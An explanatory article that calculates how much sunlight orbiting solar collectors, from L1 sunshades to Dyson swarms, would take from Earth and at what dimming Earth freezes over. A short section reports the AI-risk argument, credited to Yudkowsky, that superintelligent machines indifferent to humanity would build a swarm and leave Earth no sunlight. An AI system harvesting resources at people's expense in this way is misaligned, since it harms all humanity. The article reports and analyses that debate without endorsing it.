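# Solar Collectors in Space and the Darkening of Earth

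## What does it mean for solar collectors in space to darken Earth?

A solar collector in space is any sheet, mirror or panel that intercepts sunlight to provide usable energy. Satellites have carried small ones since the 1950s. A collector that passes between the Sun and Earth casts a shadow toward Earth. A single satellite blocks too little of Earth's sunlight to measure, but collectors with a combined area larger than a planet's could block a great deal. The extreme case is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much or all of its output. Dimming is the percentage of Earth's normal sunlight that the collectors would block.

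Nobody has built enough solar collectors in space to darken Earth. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a review of the idea and its physics by the astronomer Jason Wright, calls such structures "entirely hypothetical objects". The question is therefore how much light Earth would lose if someone did put collectors on that scale into a given orbit, and what effects the loss would have. People who study the risks of advanced AI ask this because an industry run by very capable machines might have both the means to build a swarm of collectors and a reason to want one.

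### The Sun's output and Earth's share

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, evenly in all directions. Astronomers calculate this from measurements of the total solar irradiance, the power that crosses one square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance. *IAU 2015 Resolution B2 on Recommended Zero Points* (2015), a standard of the International Astronomical Union, gives the irradiance as 1,361 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of 1 watt per square metre. Multiplying this by the area of a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to Earth (about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres) gives 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts.

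Earth catches very little of this. It blocks light as a flat disc of its own radius would, so its share is the area of that disc divided by the area of the whole sphere (arithmetic):

- Earth's disc: π × (6.371 × 10⁶ m)² = 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m²
- Sphere at Earth's distance: 4π × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)² = 2.812 × 10²³ m²
- Earth's share: 1.275 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 2.812 × 10²³ = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* gives this share as 0.000000045%. The ratio matters to both sides of the later argument about what the builders of a swarm of collectors would do. They would lose a negligible amount of light by leaving Earth its share, but because the share is so small, Earth could also lose all of it in a project whose builders had no particular interest in Earth.

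Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the 1,361 watts per square metre, divided by four, average about 340 watts per square metre over the globe at the top of the atmosphere. Insolation, the solar power that reaches a given area of Earth, varies with latitude, season and cloud, but solar irradiance hardly varies. *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (2016) puts its changes at about 0.08%, or roughly 1 watt per square metre. A much smaller dimming would be hidden by the Sun's ordinary variability.

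### What Dyson proposed

The idea of surrounding a star with collectors entered science in 1960, in a short report on how to look for extraterrestrials. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, reasoned that any technical species older than ours would have expanded until it ran short of matter or energy. In our own solar system he took the outer limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the total output of the Sun, and he gave three reasons why using that much was not absurd:

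- Growth of 1% a year multiplies an industry a trillion times in about 3,000 years.
- Taking Jupiter apart would need only as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery.

Dyson wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system." He wanted astronomers to search for the waste heat that a species living this way would have to get rid of, which would make its star appear as a dark object glowing in the infrared. His example would not have dimmed Earth's daylight, because a layer at twice Earth's distance from the Sun lies outside Earth's orbit and never comes between Earth and the Sun.

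Dyson meant a swarm of separate objects, but many people believe he meant a solid shell. The mistake is partly understandable, because his report refers to a spherical shell revolving around the Sun. Readers wrote to the journal to object, and Wright recounts that Dyson replied in print the same year that a rigid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". The misconception persisted despite this correction. Robert Bradbury (2001) recalled in a mailing-list message that one science magazine was calling Dyson's structure a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson blamed his own phrase "artificial biosphere", which science-fiction writers took for a rigid structure with aliens living on it.

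The physics supports the correction, because a star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform shell around it. Nothing holds the shell in place, so any small push sets it drifting towards the star. Wright finds that the pressure of the star's light does not re-centre the shell either. The science site FirstPrinciples reports that the engineer Colin McInnes found in 2025 that a rigid sphere can be stable if two stars are present, but the Sun has no companion.

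Unlike a shell, a swarm grows one collector at a time. Its coverage, meaning the share of an imaginary sphere around the Sun that collectors block, can have any value from zero to 100%, so Earth could darken gradually. The builders could also choose which orbits to fill first. Astronomers already allow for unfinished swarms. *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) searched infrared satellite data for "pure" spheres, which hide their star completely, and "partial" ones, which do not. It found very few candidates around other stars, all of them ambiguous.

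In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the power they command. A civilisation whose swarm of collectors took all the Sun's light would be Type II. Slides hosted by the SETI Institute (2018) give round figures of about 10¹³ watts for humanity, 10¹⁶ for a planet (Type I), 4 × 10²⁶ for a star (Type II) and 10³⁶ for a galaxy (Type III).

### Why a large industry might leave Earth for sunlight

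Nearly all the energy that machines use, whether in a data centre or a factory, ends up as heat. On Earth, that heat has to escape to space as infrared radiation, and the planet must get hotter to radiate more. This effect is tiny today. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate that humanity's energy use averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

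The effect does not stay tiny if energy use keeps growing. Suppose an industry on Earth, running on nuclear fuel, gave off waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Balbi and Lingam supply a formula for the warming, which follows from setting the heat Earth receives equal to the heat it radiates:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is Earth's present average surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the total solar irradiance, and A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3). With the numbers put in (arithmetic):

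- Waste heat: 1% of 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W = 1.74 × 10¹⁵ W, about 85 times what humanity uses now
- Per square metre: 1.74 × 10¹⁵ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 3.4 W/m²
- Inside the bracket: 4 × 3.4 ÷ (0.7 × 1,361) = 0.0143, and 1.0143^¼ − 1 = 0.00355
- Warming: 288 × 0.00355 = 1.0 kelvin, or 1.0 °C

The real figure would probably be higher. The formula holds the albedo and the atmosphere fixed, but warming melts reflective ice and adds water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 kelvin, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

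One degree of warming is bearable, but not much more is. Balbi and Lingam assume that a rapid rise of about 6 kelvin could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. By the same formula, waste heat would cause that much warming at about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times present use (arithmetic). The Sun's output is nearly 40 billion times that power. An owner who didn't care about living things could let Earth get hotter, but could increase power use there by at most a few more factors of ten before the surface became too hot for ordinary machinery.

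Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. But their output is limited, since even perfect panels over all land and sea would yield only 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and nothing could grow beneath them. Collecting power in space and beaming it down does not help, because the power still ends up as heat on Earth. To escape the limit, an industry has to use the energy in space too, where it can add radiators as it grows.

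Fuel is the other constraint, though a growing industry would reach it much later. The oceans contain about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion researchers hope to use as fuel. Fusing all of it would release around 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, which the Sun gives off in about half a day (arithmetic), so the oceans could not sustain an industry that used power on the scale of a star. At 10¹⁶ watts, however, the same deuterium would last some 50 million years, and an industry that stayed within Earth's heat limit would have no fuel problem.

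Estimates differ on how soon growth in energy use would reach the heat limit. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of about 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. UC San Diego describes an extrapolation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, though Murphy says explicitly that this is not a prediction. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* combines simple models of the economy and the climate, and finds either a limit within a few hundred years or no limit at all, depending on plausible assumptions about productivity and population. These sources agree on the physics of the limit but differ on how energy use will grow.

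The main uncertainty is how fast an industry run by AI would grow. Energy use would have to double between six and seven times from today's level to reach the 1% mark. That would take about 220 years at 2% growth a year, roughly the average of the industrial era, but less than seven years if energy use doubled every year.

The heat limit is a good reason to move heavy industry off Earth but a much weaker reason to enclose the Sun. Industry could move into space and stop growing at a thousandth or a billionth of the Sun's output, and Balbi and Lingam list slower or zero growth among the paths open to a technological species. Factories in orbit would lead to a darkened Earth only if somebody kept wanting more energy.

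### How the question reached the debate on AI

AI is relevant because of that assumption. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, published a model of how self-copying machines could turn the planet Mercury into a swarm. What would happen to Earth's daylight became a separate topic of discussion because of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He first posted it as a series on Twitter, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, republished it as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

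Yudkowsky was answering people who want AI developed as fast as possible and who had argued that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with Earth. He replied that leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the sunlight the swarm collects by a fraction of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but that machines indifferent to humanity would not give up even that much. He acknowledged that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight and not be content with a few gigawatts.

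### Two separate losses: light and warmth

When Yudkowsky described the gap, he specified sunlight "not transformed to infrared". The qualification matters because collectors do not destroy the energy they intercept. They use it and then have to radiate it away as waste heat, and once a swarm reaches a steady temperature, it gives off as much power as it takes in. Dyson expected his dark object to radiate as much energy as the star hidden inside it.

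Solar collectors would change the kind of radiation that reaches Earth. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, so most of its energy is emitted as visible and near-infrared light, according to NASA Earth Observatory. Collectors would be far cooler. For a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, Carrigan estimates about 300 kelvin and *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) estimates about 400. Objects that cool radiate at wavelengths of around 10 microns, some twenty times longer than green light. This radiation can warm an ocean, but plants cannot grow by it and animals cannot see by it.

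Dimming could therefore harm Earth in two ways. The loss of visible light would starve plants and then the animals that eat them, and the loss of warmth would let ice spread. These harms need separate tests because either may occur without the other. A modest dimming might leave crops enough light to grow while the climate cools dangerously, and a finished swarm might in principle keep Earth warm in permanent night.

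Earth can receive less sunlight without getting colder. Balbi and Lingam mention sunshades in space as one way to cancel the warming from waste heat. For the industry in the calculation above, this would take a dimming of about 1.4% (arithmetic). Earth's average temperature would stay the same, but plants would get about 1.4% less light.

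## How much of Earth's sunlight do collectors take from each place they could orbit?

How much light Earth loses depends more on where the collectors orbit than on how many there are. A collector dims Earth only while it is directly between part of the Sun's face and part of Earth. It can stay there permanently with little effort near L1, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun, but in most of the solar system it passes between them rarely or never. The main options are low Earth orbit, L1, a swarm well inside Earth's orbit, and a swarm beyond it.

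### Low Earth orbit

A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles Earth in about an hour and a half. For part of each orbit it crosses the daylit side and takes sunlight from the ground below. For another part it is in Earth's shadow and collects nothing. The rest of the time it is off to one side, catching light that would have missed Earth anyway. If satellites surround Earth evenly, the share of them that shades it at any moment is (arithmetic):

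share = ½ × [1 − √(1 − (R ÷ r)²)]

Here R is Earth's radius and r is the satellite's distance from Earth's centre. The share is 30% at an altitude of 550 km, 13% at 3,000 km and 0.6% at 35,800 km, where television satellites orbit.

To dim Earth by 1%, collectors have to block 1% of its disc, which is about 1.3 million square kilometres. If 30% of them are in front of Earth at a time, that takes 4.2 million square kilometres of panels facing the Sun, roughly the area of the European Union and far beyond today's satellite plans. *A LEO-Based Solar-Shade System to Mitigate Global Warming* (Suresh and Meulenberg, 2009) proposes blocking about 1% of the sunlight with a ring of thin panels at 2,000 to 4,000 km, covering an area equal to up to 4% of Earth's surface (20 million square kilometres). Evenly spaced panels facing the Sun at 3,000 km would need about half that area (arithmetic), so the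 paper's figure looks larger than necessary.

How much of Earth's sunlight a ring of collectors takes also depends on the tilt of its orbit. A ring that passes over the noon side always has some collectors between Earth and the Sun. A ring above the line between day and night can stay in sunlight around the clock and take almost none of Earth's light. Suresh and Meulenberg wanted both kinds, with a shade ring above 3,000 km and a power ring at about 2,000 km that is always in sunlight. An operator who only wanted power would therefore have a selfish reason to start with the always-sunlit orbit, which also does Earth the least harm.

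Collectors in low orbit can also fairly easily darken some latitudes more than others. In Suresh and Meulenberg's simple climate model, blocking 1% of the sunlight cools the planet by about 1.1 °C on average, but a ring that passes near the poles lowers peak summer temperatures there by almost 3 °C. Tilting the ring would put more than three times as much of its shadow on latitudes above 65°.

### L1

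An object closer to the Sun than Earth normally orbits faster and pulls ahead. At L1, Earth's gravity offsets just enough of the Sun's that the object takes exactly a year to orbit, so it stays on the line between Earth and the Sun. Every square metre of collector there shades Earth all the time.

The area needed follows from apparent sizes. Seen from Earth, a disc exactly hides the Sun if it is smaller than the Sun in the same proportion as it is nearer. To block a fraction f of the Sun's disc from a distance d, collectors need a total area of:

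A = f × π × (R☉ × d ÷ 1 AU)²

R☉ is the Sun's radius, and 1 AU (astronomical unit) is the distance from Earth to the Sun. At L1 (arithmetic):

- Radius of a disc that just hides the Sun: 6.957 × 10⁸ m × 1.5 × 10⁹ m ÷ 1.496 × 10¹¹ m = 6.98 × 10⁶ m, or about 7,000 km
- Area of that disc: 1.53 × 10¹⁴ m², or 153 million km²
- Area for 1% dimming: 1.5 million km², about the size of Mongolia
- Area for 9% dimming: 14 million km², about the size of Antarctica

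Sánchez and McInnes (2015) give the same formula in *Optimal Sunshade Configurations for Space-Based Geoengineering near the Sun-Earth L1 Point*. They find that a 1.7% dimming requires a disc with a radius of 915 km, or an area of 2.6 million square kilometres.

The formula works best for small shades. Because the Sun is not a point of light, a shadow from L1 spreads until it is slightly wider than Earth, and about 18% of the light a small shade blocks would have missed the planet. As the shade grows, part of it no longer lies in front of the Sun for people near the edge of Earth's daylit side. A shade that blocks 9% of Earth's sunlight needs only a few per cent more area for this reason. But to hide the whole Sun from everyone on the daylit side at once, a shade would need a radius of about 13,300 km and 3.6 times the area that the formula gives (arithmetic).

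*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also places a shade at L1, meant to block the Sun completely in the distant future, after the Sun has swollen. The shade would have to span at least 54° of the sky, compared with about half a degree for the Sun today.

Collectors that dimmed Earth by 1% from L1 would have an area of 1.53 × 10¹² square metres. Sunlight there is about 2% stronger than at Earth, so they would catch 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) gives human energy use in 2019 as 18.5 terawatts (1.85 × 10¹³ watts). The collectors would therefore receive about a hundred times what humanity uses, before any conversion losses. The same panels would do almost as well anywhere else at Earth's distance from the Sun, so L1 has no special advantage for collecting energy. Its short, steady distance from Earth might help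 with communication or with beaming power home, but the people who have designed structures for L1 wanted them for shade.

### What a shade at L1 would weigh

Those designs come from research on climate change. Most aim to dim sunlight by about 1.7%, which Sánchez and McInnes say is enough to offset the average warming from doubling carbon dioxide. Their masses show how small a structure could noticeably darken Earth.

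Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. On a thin sheet, the push cancels part of the Sun's gravity and moves the balance point towards the Sun, where the sheet has to be larger to block the same share of light. A heavier sheet balances closer to L1, but the required mass grows without limit as the balance point approaches L1. Farther towards the Sun, the required area keeps growing. Sánchez and McInnes find the lowest mass at about 2.44 million km from Earth.

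A team at the European Space Agency has since put this trade-off into a convenient form. Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Deflective Sunshades*, set the push of sunlight equal to the leftover pull towards the Sun:

M = 2 × κ × P × A ÷ a

M is the mass of the shade, P is the pressure of sunlight at the shade, A is the area facing the Sun, and a is the leftover acceleration that sunlight has to cancel. κ measures how hard light pushes on the material, and is 1 for a perfect mirror facing the Sun. Such a mirror would weigh at least 280 million tonnes if it dimmed Earth by 1.7%. For a black sheet that sheds all its heat from the side facing Earth, κ is about 0.17, because the departing heat pushes the sheet back toward the Sun. This lowers the minimum mass for the same dimming to 48 million tonnes.

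Since κ is the main thing a designer can change, the lighter designs bend sunlight slightly as it passes through, so that it misses Earth but hardly pushes on the shade. In *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft* (2006), the astronomer Roger Angel proposed reducing sunlight by 1.8% with a cloud of transparent screens, each about a metre across, with a total mass of about 20 million tonnes. The area he calculated rises from 3.4 million square kilometres at the classical L1 point to 9.4 million at twice that distance from Earth. The area at L1 is about a quarter larger than the simple formula gives, mainly because the Moon's pull makes Earth wobble partly out of the shadow. Sánchez and McInnes calculate a lower mass, 14 million tonnes, for a shade with the same optical properties.

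Newer transparent designs would be much lighter. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (Borgue and Hein, 2021) describes a patterned film that sunlight would barely push. The whole system would weigh 620,000 tonnes and need 100 to 1,000 launches a year for ten years. Marazzato and colleagues doubt that anyone could build it soon. They point out that the pattern on one version would be finer than the wavelength of visible light, so the simple optics behind the design would not apply. They also note that nobody has shown how to make such films on this scale.

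István Szapudi's 2023 proposal, *Solar radiation management with a tethered sun shield*, avoids the minimum mass in a different way. A cable connects the shade to a counterweight nearer the Sun, whose weight holds the shade against the push of sunlight. According to the University of Hawaii's *Sun ‘umbrella’ tethered to asteroid might help mitigate climate change*, the shade would weigh about 35,000 tons, or 1% of the total, and the counterweight could be asteroid material or lunar dust. The total would therefore be about 3.5 million tons. The problem is the cable, which Marazzato and colleagues say would have to be one to three million kilometres long.

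Their own design uses ordinary aluminium. Light glances off a mirror that is nearly edge-on to the Sun and pushes it only slightly. In theory, a tilt of less than a tenth of a degree would deflect the light enough to miss Earth, and the shade would weigh only about 700 tonnes. But it would need an enormous sheet of perfectly reflective, impossibly thin material. With foil a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the best compromise is a set of hollow cones with sides at 15.3° to the sunlight, 1.89 million km from Earth. They would weigh 42.5 million tonnes, about twice as much as Angel's screens from 2006. Other designs since then are much lighter, but this is the newest one that uses familiar materials.

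To fit inside SpaceX's Starship rocket, the team's shade would consist of 44 billion folded cones of just under a kilogram each. At 150 tonnes per launch, this would take about 283,000 launches, or almost 80 years at ten a day. The true number would probably be higher, because Starship can carry 150 tonnes only to low Earth orbit and the shade's estimated mass leaves out frames and control systems. Other groups would avoid most launches by using material already in space. Marazzato and colleagues describe DimSun, a 2025 concept from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which would grind small asteroids into dust at L1 and use spacecraft to keep the cloud together. *Long-span fiber composite truss made by coreless filament winding* develops lightweight supports for another concept, the International Planetary Sunshade, a thin foil that might use lunar or asteroid material.

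Most of these savings would not help someone who wanted power, because a collector has to absorb light, and light that is only redirected provides no energy unless something else catches it. If a collector sheds its heat equally from both sides, κ is one half, and a 1% dimming takes at least 80 million tonnes of collectors with a combined area of 3.7 million square kilometres (arithmetic from the formula of Marazzato and colleagues). Sunlight would barely accelerate collectors with heavy machinery attached, so they could stay close to L1, where 1.5 million square kilometres is enough, but their total mass would be higher.

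These projects are large for humanity but not absurd. Sánchez and McInnes note that civil engineering projects on Earth already reach tens of millions of tonnes, and give the Three Gorges Dam in China as an example.

### A swarm inside Earth's orbit

Collectors orbiting the Sun well inside Earth's orbit would spend almost all their time outside the path of sunlight to Earth. At Mercury's distance, the light travelling from the Sun's face to Earth passes through a circle about 430,000 km in radius. That circle covers about 0.0014% of the sphere at that distance, so the same share of an evenly spread swarm would be in it at any moment. Each collector in the circle would also hide very little of the Sun. Even Mercury removes only about 0.003% of Earth's sunlight when it crosses the Sun's face. All these figures are calculated.

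Earth still loses light, because new collectors enter the circle as others leave. If the swarm is even, it blocks the same share of sunlight in every direction, including Earth's. Average dimming therefore equals coverage. As long as few collectors overlap, coverage is simply their total area divided by the area of the sphere. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, a paper on what abandoned swarms would leave behind, defines it this way:

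coverage = N × A ÷ (4πR²)

N is the number of collectors, A is the area of each, and R is their distance from the Sun. His earlier paper, *Ground to Dust* (2025), uses the same approximation for thin swarms.

In a dense swarm, some collectors end up in the shadow of others and block nothing new. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a later paper by Wright, deals with this by assuming that collectors follow random orbits. If τ stands for their total area divided by the area of the sphere, then:

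dimming = 1 − e^(−τ)

The exponential appears because each thin layer of collectors removes a fraction of the light that passes through the layers before it. When τ is 0.01, dimming is 1% and overlap hardly matters. When τ is 0.1, dimming is 9.5%. A random swarm with as much area as the entire sphere (τ = 1) would take 63% of Earth's light, and one with three times that area (τ = 3) would take about 95%.

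A real swarm with high coverage could not stay random for long. Lacki estimates that collisions would begin to destroy a full, unguided swarm within about one orbit, which at Mercury's distance is 88 days. The builders would have to steer the collectors, and could also steer them out of each other's shade, although Wright thinks it may be impossible to avoid all overlap. The random case therefore roughly describes a swarm whose builders prevent collisions but make little effort to prevent shading. Wright finds that when material is limited, such a swarm does the most work at a τ of a few, which would leave Earth with very little sunlight. He also finds little gain per gram once a swarm uses about 10% of the star's light. A builder trying to save material might stop there, but Earth would still be about 10% dimmer.

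An even swarm that captures 1% of the Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, takes 1% of Earth's sunlight anywhere inside Earth's orbit. Distance from the Sun changes only the collector area needed, which is 4.2 × 10²⁰ square metres at Mercury's distance and nearly seven times as much just inside Earth's orbit (arithmetic). Wright finds that a small amount of material does the most work as close to the star as the equipment can survive, so the first collectors might well orbit closer in than Mercury.

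### Why a flat swarm could be worse

The planets orbit in nearly the same plane, and builders who took their material from planets might fill orbits near that plane first. Lacki notes that covering a star in all directions takes orbits at every tilt, but an unfinished swarm has no need of them. Suppose the collectors stay within an angle i of the plane of Earth's orbit, as seen from the Sun. They then occupy a band whose area is sin i of the whole sphere. The same collectors packed evenly into this band dim Earth more than an even swarm by a factor of 1 ÷ sin i (arithmetic):

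- Within 30° of the plane: 2 times as much
- Within 10°: 5.8 times as much
- Within 1°: 57 times as much

A swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's light could dim Earth by nearly 6% if it stayed within 10° of the plane of Earth's orbit. A continuous belt at Mercury's distance from the Sun, just tall enough to hide the Sun from Earth, would reach 0.42° above and below that plane. It would block all of Earth's sunlight while capturing only about 0.7% of the Sun's output.

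Tilting a thin belt of collectors slightly out of Earth's orbital plane would greatly reduce the time it shades Earth. Mercury's orbit is tilted 7° from Earth's, so a very thin belt in Mercury's orbital plane would pass between Earth and the Sun for only about a week each May and November. Earth would have full sunlight for the rest of the year (arithmetic). The total power of an unfinished swarm is therefore a poor guide to how dark Earth would be. Builders who wanted to spare Earth could choose orbits that leave a gap for its sunlight.

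### A swarm beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit, such as Dyson's layer at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, cannot shade Earth, even when it is complete. But the collectors would hide the stars and send some heat back towards Earth.

The disadvantage for the builders is that a full swarm at twice Earth's distance needs 1.1 × 10²⁴ square metres of collectors, about 27 times the area needed at Mercury's distance, to capture the same power. In return, they get a colder place to dump waste heat. The share of sunlight that can do useful work, calculated with Wright's formula for an ideal machine, rises from 89% at Mercury's distance to 95% at twice Earth's. Computing benefits more, because erasing a bit takes less energy when the machine is colder. The same sunlight could support about 2.4 times as many calculations as at Mercury's distance.

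Builders with limited material would therefore do better inside Earth's orbit. If they had material to spare and wanted as much computation as possible, they would have a reason to build farther out, and Earth would keep its daylight even if no one had decided to protect it.

### The areas compared

The table shows what collectors would need and receive when Earth loses 1% of its sunlight. All figures are calculated from the formulas above for collectors that face the Sun.

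| Place | Share of collecting area in front of Earth | Area for 1% dimming | Power intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit (550 km, evenly spaced) | 30% | 4.2 × 10⁶ km² | 4 × 10¹⁵ W |
| L1 | 100% | 1.5 × 10⁶ km² | 2 × 10¹⁵ W |
| Even swarm at Mercury's distance | 0.0014% | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ km² | 3.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Swarm beyond Earth's orbit | 0% | Cannot dim Earth | Up to the Sun's full output |

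The difference between L1 and a swarm is just as large for full shading. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance as 4.21 × 10²² square metres. That is about 275 million times the 1.53 × 10¹⁴ square metres needed at L1 to hide the Sun. Hiding it from the whole daylit side of Earth would take a larger disc, but the full swarm would still have some 76 million times that disc's area.

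Collectors at L1 could therefore darken Earth while being far smaller than a Dyson swarm and too small for a distant astronomer to notice. A government or company might one day build a small version there to cool the planet. An industry that only wanted energy is much more likely to dim Earth from orbits closer to the Sun, because an evenly spread swarm around the Sun would collect nearly two billion times as much power as collectors at L1 for the same 1% loss of Earth's sunlight.

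## How much sunlight can be lost before Earth freezes over?

When Earth loses sunlight, it radiates more heat than it absorbs and cools until the two balance again. After a small dimming, it settles at a slightly lower temperature. Past the Snowball threshold, the cooling continues and ice spreads to the equator. Most recent climate models place that threshold at a 4% to 11% loss of sunlight, if infrared from the collectors does not replace what is lost.

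### How much 1% dimming would cool Earth

Earth absorbs about 70% of the 340 watts per square metre that reach the top of its atmosphere, so a 1% dimming removes about 2.4 watts per square metre. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which means that a small fall in temperature is enough to restore the balance (arithmetic):

- New temperature as a share of the old: 0.99^¼ = 0.9975
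- Cooling from the surface average of 288 kelvin: 288 × 0.0025 = 0.7 kelvin
- Cooling from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space: 255 × 0.0025 = 0.6 kelvin

This answer assumes that nothing else on Earth changes, but cooling alters the air, ice and clouds, and these changes (feedbacks) more than double the cooling. Research on carbon dioxide gives an estimate of the total. The 1.7% dimming that most sunshade designers aim for would cancel the average warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Each 1% of dimming should therefore cool Earth by about 1.8 °C (3 ÷ 1.7), with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.4 °C, compared with 1.1 °C in Suresh and Meulenberg's simple model.

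Water vapour is the strongest feedback. Cold air holds less of this greenhouse gas, so more heat escapes to space. Voigt and Marotzke (2009), in *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, simulated a 9% drop in sunlight. As the planet froze, the share of the surface's radiated heat that escaped to space rose from 60% to 86%, entirely because the air became drier.

Snow and ice add to the cooling because they reflect far more sunlight than the dark water or soil they cover. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so their effect is harder to predict, and models differ on it. One feedback works against the cooling, because the upper air in the tropics cools more than the surface and so radiates less heat to space than it otherwise would.

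### Why the cooling can run away

Suppose that each degree of cooling causes a further f degrees through feedbacks, including each degree that the feedbacks themselves add. The total is then the original cooling divided by (1 − f). To turn 0.7 °C into 1.8 °C, f has to be about 0.6. If f reached 1, the cooling would have no limit.

Ice can raise f that high because each degree of latitude it advances towards the equator adds more reflected sunlight than the one before. A one-degree belt of ocean has twice the area at the equator as at 60°, and each square metre receives more sunlight over the year.

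In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko and the American William Sellers each calculated how much the Sun would have to dim to start a runaway freeze. They divided Earth into belts of latitude and balanced the energy entering and leaving each one, including heat carried in from warmer belts. *Tracing the Snowball bifurcation of aquaplanets through time reveals a fundamental shift* (Feulner, Bukenberger and Petri, 2023) credits them with the first such estimates. According to *The faint young Sun problem* (2012), early models with today's continents froze at a dimming of only 2 to 5%. More sophisticated models in the 1990s raised the threshold to 10 to 15%, and to as much as 18% for a planet with no land.

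The same ice that causes the runaway also makes it hard to reverse. Take a frozen Earth under normal sunlight, and assume that it reflects 60% of that light and that 86% of the surface's heat escapes, as at the end of Voigt and Marotzke's simulation (arithmetic):

- Sunlight absorbed: 0.4 × 340 = 136 W/m²
- Heat the surface must radiate to lose that much: 136 ÷ 0.86 = 158 W/m²
- Surface temperature at which it does so: 230 kelvin, or −43 °C

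At today's level of sunlight, Earth has two stable climates, the present one and a frozen one. The Sun would have to be about twice as bright to raise the frozen planet's average temperature to the freezing point, although ice near the equator would start to melt well before that.

### What happens when climate models dim the Sun

The models of 1969 divided the Earth into latitude belts, while modern ones calculate winds, ocean currents and drifting sea ice in three dimensions. Voigt and Marotzke used a modern model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. They kept today's continents and vegetation, set greenhouse gases to pre-industrial levels, and reduced the sunlight all at once to see whether the Earth would freeze over.

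| Dimming | Time until sea ice covers every ocean |
|---|---|
| 6% | Not within 1,000 years |
| 9% | 480 years |
| 13% | 285 years |
| 25% | 109 years |
| 50% | 37 years |

In this model, the threshold for Earth to freeze over lies between a 6% and a 9% loss of sunlight. Even with almost no sunlight, the oceans took 14 years to freeze over.

The delay comes from heat stored in the ocean. Seawater grows denser all the way down to its freezing point, so water that cools at the surface sinks and warmer water takes its place. Ice can't cover the whole ocean until most of the water beneath has cooled almost to freezing. Voigt and Marotzke found that an equation for the average temperature of the ocean reproduces both the threshold and most of the freezing times fairly well:

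c × dθ/dt = (1 − α) × S ÷ 4 − ε × σ × θ⁴

Here θ is the ocean's average temperature in kelvin, c is the heat needed to warm the water under each square metre by one degree, α is the share of sunlight reflected, S is the total solar irradiance, ε is the share of heat that escapes, and σ is the constant that links temperature to radiated heat. The ocean averages 4.35 °C and freezes at −1.9 °C. Holding it at the freezing point takes (271.25 ÷ 277.5)⁴ = 91.3% of today's sunlight, a dimming of 8.7%.

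It is slightly surprising that the equation works so well, because it leaves out the spread of reflective ice. Voigt and Marotzke suspect that, at this level of dimming, the equation also leaves out enough of the opposite effect, from ocean currents and other processes that would slow the freeze, to cancel the error.

The early pace of the freeze is a poor guide to how fast it will finish. At 9% dimming, ice took 431 years to cover the first half of the ocean and only about 45 years to cover the rest.

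*Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the newest model study, puts the threshold lower. It used a Japanese climate model, also with today's continents and pre-industrial greenhouse gases. At 9% dimming, the model's oceans froze over in about 430 years, close to the Hamburg result. They also froze over at 6%, after about 1,330 years. At 4%, they had not frozen over after 2,000 years, but sea ice was still spreading slowly when the run ended. The threshold in this model is therefore between 4% and 6%, or conceivably a little below 4%.

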